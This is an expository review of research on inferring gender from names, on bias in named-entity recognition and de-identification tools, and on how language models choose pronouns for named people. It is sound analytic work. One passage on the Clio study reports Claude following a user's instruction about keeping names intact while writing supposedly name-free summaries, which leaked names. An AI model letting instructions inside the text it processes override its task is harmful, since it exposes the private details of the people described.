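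In *Nonbinary Systems*, Strauss, Borges and colleagues (2020), a group of mostly non-binary planetary scientists, review gender studies in their own field. Many of those studies assigned gender from first names and removed anyone whose name was unclear, so, they write, a non-binary scientist is either put in the wrong category or left out. Some of the studies excused this by saying that non-binary people were too few to be statistically significant. Strauss and colleagues respond with surveys that did ask, in which non-binary people made up 0.5% and 1.1% of respondents at a NASA research centre in two different years, 1.1% in a professional society and 13% at one conference. The conference figure comes from a feedback form and probably reflects who attended, but misclassifying or excluding even 1% of a profession affects real colleagues.

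### Names that lose their gender in Latin letters

Chinese women are often misgendered, largely because of romanized spelling. Zhang Wei may be 张伟, a masculine name, or 张薇, a feminine one, and an English-language database stores both as the same string. More reference data cannot restore the difference. Spanish names keep their gender cues in English databases, and Genderize.io made fewer errors with Hispanic respondents than with most other groups.

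The errors do not fully cancel out, because the tool labels far more Chinese women as men than Chinese men as women. At the published rates, in a group of 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men, Genderize.io would label 57 of the women and 13 of the men as women, giving a share of 35% women instead of 50%. A single correction would not work for all Asian names, because women were 76% of misgendered Chinese respondents and 88% of misgendered Vietnamese respondents, but 46% of misgendered Japanese respondents.

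*The Legibility Gap* (August 2026) ran the gender-guesser library on the names of 4.5 million scientists. The library assigned a gender to about 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but to only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones. Three other sources of gender labels produced a similar pattern. These figures measure coverage, not accuracy. Software also guessed each name's cultural origin, but the 80-point gap would remain large even if many of those guesses were wrong.

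The researchers then asked what happens when people act on such labels. Some scientists now add a citation diversity statement to their papers, reporting the gender balance of their reference list as estimated by software. The researchers compared 216 papers that had a statement with 432 similar papers from the same journals. Women's names made up 30.8% of the cited authors in papers with a statement and 23.8% in the others. Men's names were about equally common in both. The difference came from names the software could not classify as male or female, whose share was 8.6 percentage points lower in the papers with statements.

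The citation data show that people whose gender the software couldn't infer from their names, men and women together, got a smaller share of citations. The researchers conclude that women with East Asian names lose citations to women with Western ones, but the data cannot quite show that, because the software can't identify which of the unclassified names belong to women. Authors who add these statements may also differ from other authors in ways that the matching missed.

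The two experiments in the same study are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew each scholar's gender. Participants picked six academics for a real advertisement from profiles that gave first names in Latin spelling. Half of them then learned what percentage of their picks were women, and everyone picked a seventh. Among 750 Americans, 21.1% of those who received this feedback chose a woman from a Western country as their seventh pick, compared with 10.8% of those who didn't. For women from Asian countries, the share was 10.8% with feedback and 8.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with Chinese and South Korean participants, feedback raised the share choosing a Western woman from 7.8% to 17.7%, but the share choosing an Asian woman only from 8.1% to 9.0%.

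Names written in Latin letters thus pose some of the same difficulty for people as for software. A university that used name-based counts to decide where it lacked women would also risk directing its efforts mainly to women whose names the tool can classify.

### Checking guesses against guesses

Few researchers have thousands of self-reports of gender, so many check a tool against other people's guesses. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* examined whether people who post programming questions prefer answers from men. Its tool for inferring gender from usernames matched crowd workers' judgments 84% of the time, but the workers agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

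The researchers say they are measuring perceived gender, which suits their question because someone who favours answers from men can only favour people they take to be men. But the 84% figure is not evidence of the users' actual gender. If a programmer called Maria Keller posts as "mark_codes", and both the tool and the crowd workers label her a man, the test counts that label as correct. The researchers note that some women choose male-sounding usernames to avoid bias.

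Human judges also have their own habits when guessing gender. Of the 17 usernames that the tool could not classify, the crowd workers labelled 14 male. A tool trained to imitate such judges would score better on this test and might well misgender more women.

At one point the study mixes two standards, perceived gender and real gender. The tool had labelled 44 usernames female, and the workers disagreed with 18 of those labels. The researchers reviewed the 18, decided that the tool was right about nine, and changed the human answers to match, which raised the overall score to 86%. But if the aim is to predict how people perceive a username, the workers' perceptions cannot be mistaken. Correcting them makes sense only if the aim is to predict the user's real gender, which nobody had asked about.

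Construct validity is how well an indicator, such as a first name, measures the concept a study is about. Gautam and colleagues point out that "gender" in a study may mean a person's identity, their socialisation, how they express themselves or how others perceive them. These can differ for one person, and a name may be a fair indicator of one and a poor indicator of another. In their example, an analysis of a large archive of papers on language technology used the same name-based labels to study who writes the papers and whom other researchers cite. Authorship is a matter of identity, but perception may matter more in citation.

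Van Buskirk and colleagues defend the labels differently. They argue that a name has no true gender, only a consensus about its gender, which their classifier estimates. This describes the output accurately, but it also means that the label on a researcher's record reflects what other people would assume. A study that uses such labels to report "the share of women" therefore needs a further argument to connect them to the researchers' actual genders.

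### The case for counting in bulk

Suppose the editors of a sociology journal want to know what share of its authors since 1990 were women. They have only the authors' names, and many of the authors have retired or died. Researchers disagree about whether the editors should infer gender from the names.

Van Buskirk and colleagues acknowledge that classifying names can misgender individuals but can also reveal population-wide inequalities that nobody could otherwise study. They don't claim to have settled whether researchers should do it, but they say anyone who does should use a non-profit method with open code and data and assumptions that others can inspect. In support of their method, they report that it estimated one of their sets of researchers to be 73.2% men, compared with 72.7% according to the existing labels.

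An estimate that close requires the tool to mislabel about as many women as men. In the previous section's group of 700 men and 300 women, a tool that mislabelled 5% of each reported 320 women. It mislabelled 35 men, so to report 300 women it would have to mislabel 35 women too. That is nearly 12% of the women, more than twice the error rate for men. Van Buskirk and colleagues point out that a tool cannot have both equal error rates and a correct count when the groups differ in size and it makes any mistakes.

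Lockhart and colleagues' survey allows a rough test on people who gave their own gender. Women were 41.1% of the respondents whom Genderize.io labelled. At the calculated error rates, the tool would report between 39.5% and 40.3%, depending on how it labelled the non-binary respondents, so its estimate is about a point too low. The error runs in the opposite direction from the example of the 700 men and 300 women because here the tool mislabelled women much more often than men.

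The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey provides an outside count to compare with the computer science study. Women made up 16% of full professors, 20% of associate professors and 25% of assistant professors according to the researchers' labels, compared with 18%, 22% and 28% in the Taulbee Survey. The two counts don't cover exactly the same people, but the labels were two or three percentage points lower at every rank.

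Errors of this size matter little to a claim that women are badly under-represented among computer science professors. The researchers labelled 20% of the group as women. For the true share to be half, more than a third of the people they labelled men would have to be women, and their survey found no woman mislabelled as a man. But if Genderize.io reported 35% women among a journal's Chinese authors, the true figure could be half.

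Estimating trends is riskier than estimating totals. Suppose women are 40% of the sociology journal's authors every year, while authors with Chinese names grow from 5% to 30% of the total. If the tool makes the published errors on the Chinese names and mislabels 5% of the other women and 2% of the other men, it would report that the share of women fell from 38.8% to 36.6%, and the editors might look for the cause of a decline that never happened.

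### Five principles and a refusal

Lockhart and colleagues offer five principles, and they say that the data and the question determine which one fits. Applied to the editors' archive, the principles lead to quite different studies:

| Principle | What the editors would do |
|---|---|
| Refuse when the inference isn't justified | Give up the count, or survey the authors who are still alive |
| Use names only to study how others see people | Ask whether reviewers favoured names they read as male, and not who the authors were |
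| Fit the method to the population | Use reference data from the authors' own countries and periods |
| Keep to groups that the tool reads well | Leave out most authors with Chinese names |
| Report totals only, and check them on the same population | Publish one share of women, with its error measured by a survey |

The principle about how others see people counts against the editors' project, because the editors want to know who their authors were, but the principle about totals permits it. Lockhart and colleagues give the share of men among sociology authors as an example of a total they could responsibly estimate, because their survey measured the size and direction of the error. They accept some counting by name, but object to doing it without a check and to using the labels as facts about each person in further analysis.

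Keeping to readable names makes the labels more accurate, but the editors would learn mostly about authors with Western names, who would make up a shrinking share as the journal became more international. Fitting the method to the population is not clearly safer. Van Buskirk and colleagues found that country-specific tables did not reliably help, and Lockhart and colleagues cite work suggesting that extra information such as geography can widen the differences in error between groups.

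Checking the total is the best of the five for this case, but the editors can survey only living authors who can be found and who reply. If the names have changed over thirty years, an error rate measured on authors from 2020 won't hold for those from 1990. The editors can reduce one kind of error without asking anyone, by adding up probabilities instead of labels. An author called Leslie then adds 0.77 to the count of women and 0.23 to the count of men, without the editors having to decide that author's gender.

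Gautam and colleagues accept research on names themselves, such as testing whether a language model connects the name Marius with the pronoun "he". They find it marginally acceptable to give imaginary people gendered names to test a model for bias, though they worry that this entrenches the belief that names reveal gender. They consider it unacceptable to report results about real people based on names alone. For example, a language researcher who found many papers by people called Madeleine could not reliably conclude how many women publish in the field without asking those people their gender.

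They borrow the reasoning from Weitman, a sociologist who wrote about names in 1981. On this view, a name is evidence about whoever gave it, usually parents, and about the groups those parents belonged to. A list of the journal's authors could therefore show how sociologists' parents named their children, but not who the sociologists are.

Their paper also sets out questions for anyone planning such a study, and the editors can try to answer them:

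- **Are they studying names, or people through their names?** People, which is the use that Gautam and colleagues reject.
- **What is the context, and is software needed to answer the question?** The authors come from several countries and three decades. Software is needed only if the editors insist on covering everyone. They could interview some authors, or read biographical notes for a sample.
- **Which harms could follow, and who gains or loses power?** The editors would misgender some authors, leave non-binary authors no place in the count, and create a file of labels about people who never agreed to it.
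- **Is it still worth doing?** Gautam and colleagues ask researchers to treat "no" as a real option.

In 2012 two researchers published gender labels alongside the names of people who write about language technology. Other researchers still use the list. Van Buskirk and colleagues made it one of their 36 sources and one of their three test sets, and the figure they treat as the target for their estimate, 72.7% men, also comes from it. Gautam and colleagues report that such published data deadname and misgender scientists in the field, some of whom have spoken about the harm.

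*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* cites Gautam and colleagues and Weitman to support its claim that its gender labels reflect broad social patterns and not any individual's identity. Yet the study labelled 5,670 particular professors and then compared how well connected the women and the men were. Weitman's rule allows conclusions about the people who named these professors but not about the professors themselves, however many of them there are.

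### Where the disagreement lies

Part of this dispute is about error, and evidence can settle that part case by case. Gautam and colleagues say that nobody should take a name-based result seriously without self-reports from the same setting. The figures support them when the difference is small or when the tool handles a group's names poorly. When the gap is very large, the demand seems too strong. If the tool finds that women wrote 15% of the journal's articles in 1990, and most of the names are ones like Susan and Robert, the editors can conclude that women wrote few of them without knowing the precise error rate.

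Self-reports have faults too. In the surveys by Lockhart and colleagues and by the computer science researchers, about 85% of the people contacted did not answer. Among the computer scientists who did, 75% were men, while the researchers had labelled 80% of the whole group as men. Either women were more likely to reply or the labels missed some of them, and neither source alone can show which. Asking people is still the only way to learn their gender, but a survey with few replies may estimate a group's gender make-up no better than a name tool does.

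The rest of the dispute is about whether classifying someone can wrong them even when the totals are accurate and they never see the label. Lockhart and colleagues argue that it can, because research ethics requires respect for how people describe themselves, and because routine use of these tools spreads the belief that gender is binary, fixed and visible to strangers. They cite research in which people judged misgendering by an algorithm to be worse than misgendering by a person. Van Buskirk and colleagues give more weight to what would go unmeasured without name-based labels, which have made hundreds of studies feasible, including work on juries, home ownership and academic hiring.

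That argument has force for women, because these studies can help document their absence from a profession. It has much less for non-binary people, because a count of women and men made from names is wrong about them in every case, however good the name tables are. They are few enough in Lockhart and colleagues' sample to shift the share of women by less than a percentage point, so a researcher who cares only about that share can ignore them with little effect on the result. Strauss and colleagues object to leaving people out for this reason. They recommend that studies collect gender only from what people volunteer about themselves, and that researchers not let statistical significance decide whom a study of fairness includes.

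## Recognising personal names in text

Tools that infer gender usually start from a list with first names in their own column. A medical note, a court ruling or a chat message has no such column, so software has to find the names first, a task called named-entity recognition (NER). If NER misses a name, so does every program that depends on it. For example, a database of notable people built from news articles omits the person, and a program that removes names for privacy leaves the name in the text.

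### How software finds a name

Suppose a nurse writes "River texted Charlotte after the scan." An NER program splits the sentence into words and gives each one a label, such as person, place, organisation or none. It should label River and Charlotte as people and the other words as none.

Early programs looked each word up in a list of names. "River" is probably not on the list, so the program misses it. If a developer adds it, the program also marks "River" as a name in "River levels are high". "Charlotte" is on lists of both first names and cities, and a list can't show which one a writer meant. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) outlines what developers tried next. Hand-written rules, such as treating a capitalised word after "Dr" as a surname, can catch unfamiliar names but break when a text is laid out differently. Developers then turned to systems that learn from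 examples labelled by people.

A sequence tagger is a name recognition system that labels each word based on the words around it. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Mishra, He and Belli, 2020) describes a common design. The tagger first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. A neural network then processes the sentence in both directions, so that the numbers for each word also reflect the words before and after it. A final step chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole sentence.

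In the nurse's sentence, the verb is a strong clue, because people text other people, not cities. But the tagger also uses the word itself. If Charlotte almost always meant the city in North Carolina in its training articles, it may label Charlotte a place. It may give River no label, since the word could be capitalised only because it starts the sentence. The program then reports that the sentence mentions one place and no people.

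Developers can also ask a language model to list the names in a text. This needs few or no labelled examples, and the model can draw on what it has learned about names and the situation in the text. However, the model can return names that do not appear in the text, which a tagger cannot do because it only labels words already there.

### Girls' names and place names

*Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019) was the first large-scale measurement of the gender gap in NER. The researchers put the US baby names for each year from 1880 to 2018 into nine templates. One was the name alone, and the others were short sentences such as "[name] is going to school" and "[name] is a person". They ran the resulting text through five models that were widely used at the time: Flair, CoreNLP and three sizes of spaCy.

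They counted an error whenever a model failed to label the name as a person, and calculated the error rate in two ways for each sex and year:

Unweighted error = number of names missed ÷ number of names

Weighted error = number of babies with a missed name ÷ number of babies

Suppose parents used only four girls' names in one year: Emma for 14,000 babies, Charlotte for 13,000, Zelda for 2,000 and Wilhelmina for 1,000. A model that misses only Charlotte has an unweighted error of 25% and a weighted error of 43%. If it misses only Wilhelmina, the unweighted error is still 25% but the weighted error is 3%. The weighted error is closer to the share of people affected, while the unweighted error shows how well the model recognises a variety of names.

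Mehrabi and colleagues also split the errors into names given the wrong label and names given no label. In the sentence "[name] is a person", the weighted error was higher for girls' names in every comparison, and the unweighted error was higher for them in all but four, where the difference was marginal.

One reason may be that some common girls' names are also place names. Among baby names from 2018, the five most common girls' names that Flair got wrong were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora. All five are also names of cities, and Flair labelled them as places. Parents gave them to 39,471 babies that year. The five most common boys' names that it got wrong, which included Christian, Jordan and King, went to 20,930.

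Newer versions of a model did not always do better. CoreNLP 3.8 gave June no label, and version 3.9 labelled it a date. The label for Charlotte changed from location to city. The error of spaCy's medium-sized model rose from version 2.0 to 2.1, on average by twice as much for girls' names as for boys'.

Mehrabi and colleagues then examined CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5, two collections of labelled text that developers often use for training. Girls' names made up 42% of the baby names that appeared in them, compared with 62% of the distinct names in the full baby-name data. The 62% is above half because parents choose from a wider range of names for girls. The shortage of girls' names in the training text is a plausible cause of the errors, but this comparison alone cannot establish it.

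The models are now several generations old, and later tests have not shown the same consistent gap. Mansfield and colleagues tested three name-masking tools on first names from New York birth records. Amazon's tool missed fewer girls' names than boys' names, Google's missed more, and Microsoft's open-source Presidio missed about the same share of each.

### Names from different communities

Ethnicity has made more difference than gender in most of these tests. Mishra and colleagues chose 123 first names typical of women and men with Black, White, Hispanic or Muslim names, though they acknowledge that Muslim and Hispanic are not racial categories. They put the names into sentence templates in every combination, which produced 217 million sentences, and repeated the test on 289 real news sentences.

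On the templates, CoreNLP recognised 97% of White women's names and 79% of Black women's names. The gap was larger, 96% against 70%, for a tagger that used embeddings adjusted to reduce gender and ethnic bias. Five of the six systems recognised White names most accurately. The exception, a tagger that uses ELMo to build each word's embedding from its letters, recognised between 81% and 93% of each group's names. It also recognised a made-up name, Syedtiastephen, 93% of the time, compared with 30% for the large spaCy model.

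The training text of CoNLL-2003 again partly explains this. It has 148 mentions of the White men's names in the study and none of the Black women's names. Capitalisation had an even larger effect. When Mishra and colleagues lower-cased the template sentences, CoreNLP recognised fewer than 6% of the names in every group, so a tool that works on news articles may fail on chat messages.

Names that are also ordinary words cause problems in every group. Mansfield and colleagues used a dictionary database to find first names with another meaning. The three tools missed an average of 42% of these names, compared with 24% of other names. Asian names such as In, Do and My, and Black names such as Egypt and Major, were among the hardest to detect. Error rates differed even between names with similar meanings. The tools missed Joy, which the researchers classed as an Asian name, 60% less often than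 Blessing, which they classed as a Black name.

A surname helps the tools recognise a name. They missed between 25% and 37% of the New York first names when these appeared alone, but only 7% to 13% of the full names of members of Congress. The nurse's note is therefore a hard case partly because it gives "River" without a surname.

### Asking a language model

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2026), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues tested 12 language models on more than 12,000 real but uncommon names. Each name is one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. The researchers wrote two-sentence texts that would make sense with either kind of name. In one, the first sentence is about finding traces of Adomite at a work site, and the second mentions a culprit. For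 comparison, they used 200 of the most popular US baby names.

The table shows the percentage of names that each of five of the systems found. Flair is a conventional tagger, tested here in a newer version than the one Mehrabi and colleagues used, and the other four are language models.

| System | Popular names | All uncommon names | Like a place | Like an organisation | Like a mineral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
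| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 98% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 97% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 87% | 59% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.2% | 59% | 86% | 47% | 3% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 83% | 93% | 83% | 41% |

Only three of the 12 language models found more of the uncommon names than Flair did. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also produced the most false names, about one in 22 of those it returned. Many models were inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, recognised at least a tenth of the names in each uncommon category in some texts but missed the same names in others, so a program that relied on it could hide a name in one sentence and show it in the next.

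These figures come from a deliberately hard test. When Pham and colleagues gave 204 volunteers a sample of the names that models often got wrong, the volunteers identified 66% as people, compared with 97% of the popular names. The models have also improved quickly, as the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro shows, and stronger ones have come out since. Changing the instructions also helped: Gemini 2.5 Flash found 78% of the uncommon names at first, and 95% after the researchers added a warning about unusual names and a worked example. The example was almost a copy of the test, though, and a developer would have to know about a weakness in advance to write one like it.

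The researchers removed uncommon names that are also the name of a place or thing, so the test shows what happens to someone called Italys, one of its examples, but not to someone called Charlotte. Another of their experiments, which used Clio, gives some evidence on names like Charlotte. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its model Claude without revealing who they are. Clio prompts Claude to summarise each conversation without any names, but about 7.6% of the summaries still contained the popular name from the conversation. Most of these were names such as Austin and Virginia that are also places.

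The uncommon names appeared in 3.9% of summaries on average. This share rose to 18.2% when the user's message also asked Claude to keep the name intact even if it looked like a typo. The user meant this request to apply to the rewriting task in the conversation, but Claude apparently followed it while writing the summary. Someone with an unusual name has good reason to make such a request.

In *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Multicultural Name Recognition*, Phonchai, Siripong and colleagues (2025) gave a model isolated names and had it state their cultural origin. This does not test whether the model can find names in a text. The paper's introduction also describes the 93.1% accuracy as "projected".

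### Removing names from medical and legal text

De-identification means removing details that could identify someone, so that hospitals can share notes with researchers or courts can publish rulings. In the United States, one legal route for sharing health records requires removing 18 kinds of information, including names. If a name is missed, everyone who receives the text can see it.

The most detailed test of name recognition is *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 100 real hospital discharge notes, marked where the names were, and filled the gaps with names from 16 sets that differed by gender, race, popularity and decade. They ran the resulting 16,000 notes, which contained 116,160 mentions of names, through nine tools. Flair did best, finding 97.4% of the mentions, and spaCy did worst, finding 62.9%. Microsoft's service found 96.0%, Amazon's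 92.5% and Google's 86.9%.

Flair found 97.4% of names, but each note mentions about seven, so it would leave roughly one name visible for every five notes. On average, the tools found rare White names more often than moderately common Asian ones. The hardest first name to find was An, which is also an English article. All nine tools found women's names at least as well as men's.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether training data could be the cause. They retrained spaCy on 1,000 clinical notes filled with names from all 16 sets, and the share of mentions it found in new notes, containing names absent from its training, rose from 62% to 95%. When they filled the same kind of notes with only the most popular names, the share reached 74%. For NeuroNER, a tagger already trained on clinical notes, retraining on popular names alone lowered the share from 95% to 87%. These results are better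 evidence that a narrow range of names causes errors than a count of names in a training set.

Xiao and colleagues put men's and women's names into the same gaps, so a woman's name could follow "Mr" or sit beside the word "son". Most of the tools found names more often when the gender suggested by the name matched the surrounding words, although the estimates were uncertain. Such mismatches can occur in a trans woman's notes, which may have her current name beside old pronouns, or her former name beside new ones. The researchers note that records do not always contain the right pronouns for transgender and non-binary patients, and argue that tools should work anyway.

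In a later study, *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) reported much higher accuracy. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 1,000 discharge notes, and it detected 99% of all identifying details, including addresses and phone numbers as well as names. When they replaced the American details with ones typical of five other languages, the figure fell to between 75% and 83%. Training on details from all the languages raised it above 99%. The training and test notes drew their details from the same software library, which has few entries for some languages, so part of that gain may come from details that appeared in both sets.

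They also tried a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions and a worked example instead of retraining. It found 95% to 97% of the details in all five languages, but about a quarter of what it removed from the American notes was not identifying. It processed 10 words a second, while BERT processed about 2,000.

Zambare and colleagues conclude that there was no disparity between women's and men's names, because the difference was generally below five percentage points. That is a loose standard for privacy. A tool that found 98% of men's names and 94% of women's would meet it but leave women's names visible three times as often.

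### When the missed name is a former one

A name that the tool misses in a trans patient's notes can reveal that they are trans as well as identify them. Suppose a hospital shares notes about Nadia Brandt, a trans woman, and one line says that her file used to be under the name Tobias. If the tool removes "Nadia" and "Brandt" but misses "Tobias", a reader can tell from the man's name and the pronoun "she" that the patient is trans. Someone who knew her before her transition and remembers when she was in hospital may also work out who she is, and then read the rest of her medical history.

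A tool would usually recognise the name Tobias in an ordinary sentence, but former names often appear in places with little context, such as a header or a copied list. Xiao and colleagues found that two of the hardest notes in their test had names scattered through long medication histories, where the surrounding words gave few clues.

A former name can return to a patient's record after it has been removed. *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records*, a qualitative study, describes outdated names returning when one system passed information to another. A 26-year-old non-binary participant found their deadname on a prescription from a new clinician who had only ever known them by their legally changed name. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that a de-identification tool will only need to find current names.

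### The missing test of chosen names

No published test appears to measure how well software finds the names that trans and non-binary people choose for themselves. The studies that compare women's and men's names sort them by the sex on birth records or by lists with only male and female entries, so they cannot give an error rate for non-binary people or for people who took a new name as adults.

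The existing results are probably a fair guide for the many trans people who choose a traditional name. NER labels words, so it should find a trans woman called Emily as often as any other Emily in the same sentence. It is more likely to miss people who choose an unusual name or an ordinary word as their name.

The nearest measurement is for names that both sexes use. In Mansfield and colleagues' New York data, all three tools missed these names more often than names strongly tied to one sex. Amazon's tool, for example, missed 32% of them, compared with 24% of girls' names and 26% of boys' names. But the data included only 13 names used by both sexes, too few for the researchers to include in their statistical tests, and these were given to babies by their parents rather than chosen by the people who bear them.

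The most direct evidence about chosen names comes from a survey of people's concerns. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI and had them try an NER demonstration. Sixteen could think of ways that NER might harm non-binary people. Respondents noted that many non-binary people in Western countries choose names that are nature words, have unusual spellings or consist of a single letter. The demonstration did not correctly label a full name with a one-letter first name.

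Respondents worried that software might reject a job application for having no recognisable name, or classify an account as not belonging to a human. Even so, about half ranked NER as less harmful than machine translation and coreference resolution in how it represents non-binary people. Of the 19 respondents, 17 were white, and the survey did not measure how often these failures happen.

The 42% miss rate for names that are also words suggests that the concern about nature names is well founded. We don't know how many non-binary people this affects, because nobody seems to have counted how many choose such names.

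A proper test would not be hard to build. Researchers could ask volunteers for their chosen names, put those names into realistic notes with matching and mismatched pronouns, and add invented former names where hospital systems tend to leave them. They could then report the share of current and former names that each tool misses. Lists of names popular with non-binary people already exist, and *I'm fully who I am* (2023), a study of how language models write about trans and non-binary people, took names from the Nonbinary Wiki's list for its tests.

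## How a name decides the pronoun a system uses

After a program finds a person's name in a text, it often has to refer to that person again. A summary of an email from Marcus needs a pronoun for Marcus, and a French translation may need an adjective with a masculine or feminine ending. If the text doesn't give a pronoun, the program usually infers the person's gender from the name. Some programs do this even when the text gives a pronoun.

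### Where the association comes from

Each time a language model's training text contains something like "Marcus said that he", training makes "he" slightly more probable in similar sentences. After enough examples, the model strongly favours "he" after Marcus and "she" after Emily, without anyone writing a rule about either name. With a name like Leslie, the pronoun it favours depends on which Leslies the training text mentions most.

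Names pick up other associations in the same way. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested GPT2-XL, a 2019 model trained on web pages, with a sentence introducing "my best friend, Hillary". The most probable next word was "Clinton", at 46.5%. A model trained on fiction was much less likely to add the surname of someone in the news, which suggests that the associations come from the training text.

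Training can also weaken a model's associations with names. Shwartz and colleagues swapped pairs of names in short reading questions, always within one gender. A model trained on an ordinary question-answering set changed its answer in 9.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% when they trained it instead on puzzles about which of two people a sentence describes.

Some pronouns are much rarer than others in training text. In *MISGENDERED*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) found that "he" appeared in about 220 times as many documents as "xe" in a large collection of web text. "Xe" is a neopronoun, a newer pronoun that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". "They" was more common than "he", but mostly as a plural.

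*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) measured how 16 models completed phrases such as "The person who has testosterone is". Larger models tied gender more strongly to sex characteristics than smaller ones did. The study did not test names.

### A woman named Marcus

Some trans people keep their birth names. Suppose Marcus Hale is one of them and uses "she". A model has to complete the last sentence of these meeting notes:

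*Marcus Hale's pronouns are she/her. Daniel Osei chaired the meeting because he had called it. Marcus said that ___ would send the minutes.*

The name and the most recent pronoun, which refers to Daniel, both favour "he". Only the declaration in the first sentence favours "she". A model doesn't explicitly calculate odds, but they give a rough picture of how these clues combine. Suppose the name makes "he" 50 times as likely as "she", Daniel's pronoun makes it another 3 times as likely, and the declaration makes "she" 200 times as likely as "he". The odds for "she" are 200 ÷ (50 × 3), or about 1.3 to 1, so the model picks "she" only 57% of the time. Without the sentence about Daniel, it would do so 80% of the time. If that sentence stayed but the notes were long and the declaration's effect had shrunk from 200 to 20, the model would pick "she" 12% of the time. It would rarely get the pronoun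 wrong for a woman named Emily, because her name and her declaration both favour "she".

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for this competition inside models, using occupations instead of names. Their texts introduced, for example, a technician who uses "they", then a customer who uses "she", and left a blank for the technician's pronoun. They copied part of a model's internal activity from one text into its processing of another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. They found separate effects for the stated pronoun, the occupational stereotype and the most recent pronoun. A mixture of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the ten models' behaviour.

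The stated pronoun and the stereotype were hard to tell apart inside the models, apparently because both attach a pronoun to the same word. This study did not test whether names work like occupations. If they do, "Marcus uses she" and "Marcus is a man's name" may compete within the same part of the model.

If Marcus uses "they", the last sentence is also ambiguous, because "they" could mean Marcus and Daniel together. A human reader might hesitate as well, though the declaration should make the singular reading easier.

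The same association can mislead coreference resolution, which matches pronouns to names. In "Marcus told Daniel that she had been promoted", a program that expects "he" for both names may link "she" to a woman mentioned earlier, or to nobody. A summary based on the wrong link would say that someone else was promoted.

Researchers raised this problem before the current generation of models. In 2020, Cao and Daumé built datasets for testing coreference systems on neopronouns. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, later chose not to use ready-made coreference software to check their results because it fails to recognise neopronouns and certain names as referring to people. They cite Cao and Daumé and the survey by Dev and colleagues for this failure.

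### From MISGENDERED to newer models

MISGENDERED tests whether a model uses the pronouns just stated for a person. A typical item gives Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself, then leaves a blank in a sentence about Aamari. The model must fill the blank from 11 sets of pronouns. Hossain and colleagues combined these sets with 100 women's names, 100 men's names and 300 unisex names, all from US records, and tested 19 models released between 2019 and early 2023.

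On average, the models chose correctly 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. The name made a large difference:

| Type of name | Declared "she" | Declared "he" | Declared "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's | 91.4% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
| Man's | 44.2% | 92.1% | 28.3% |
| Unisex | 81.9% | 83.3% | 38.3% |

A woman named Marcus would therefore have got the right pronoun less than half the time, even right after declaring it. The models handled neopronouns best with unisex names, and the top ten names included True, Freedom, Britain and Vegas, probably because the models did not strongly associate names like these with "he" or "she".

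These results are now out of date. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in July 2025 on five newer models. GPT-4o chose correctly 95.2% of the time for "she", 98.2% for "they" and 96.1% for "xe". Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94.1%, 99.1% and 100% for the same pronouns. DeepSeek-V3 scored 21.0% for "he" but 77.9% after seeing a few worked examples, so it may have misunderstood the task more than the pronouns.

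They did not report these scores by type of name, but the totals limit how much the name could have mattered. If they kept the 2023 mix, one name in five was a man's. Even if all of GPT-4o's errors on "she" fell on men's names, it would have been right for 76% of those names, far above the earlier 44.2%. For Claude and "he", the same calculation gives a minimum of only 51% for women's names, so the name could still have had a sizeable effect.

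A second task in the same study does separate the names. Tang and colleagues gave each model a short text containing a name and a pronoun and asked whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. They counted "male" as correct for "he" and "female" as correct for "she":

| Model | "he" with a woman's name | "she" with a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
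| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 81.9% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.7% | 63.1% |

The paper's discussion describes Claude as near-perfect for every combination of name and pronoun, which its own table contradicts. But the scoring is doubtful, because a pronoun does not establish a gender. Hossain and colleagues warn that someone who uses "he" may be non-binary. If Claude answered "non-binary" for a person named Abigail who uses "he", the test marked a reasonable answer wrong. If it answered "female", it let the name outweigh the pronoun. Accuracy alone cannot show which happened.

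Choosing from a list is also an artificial task. For *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote 640 ordinary texts, such as messages about a neighbour or a teacher. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote each text as journalism or as comedy. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun, and the choice followed stereotype. With ambiguous names and other neutral terms, the models chose "he" more often than "she".

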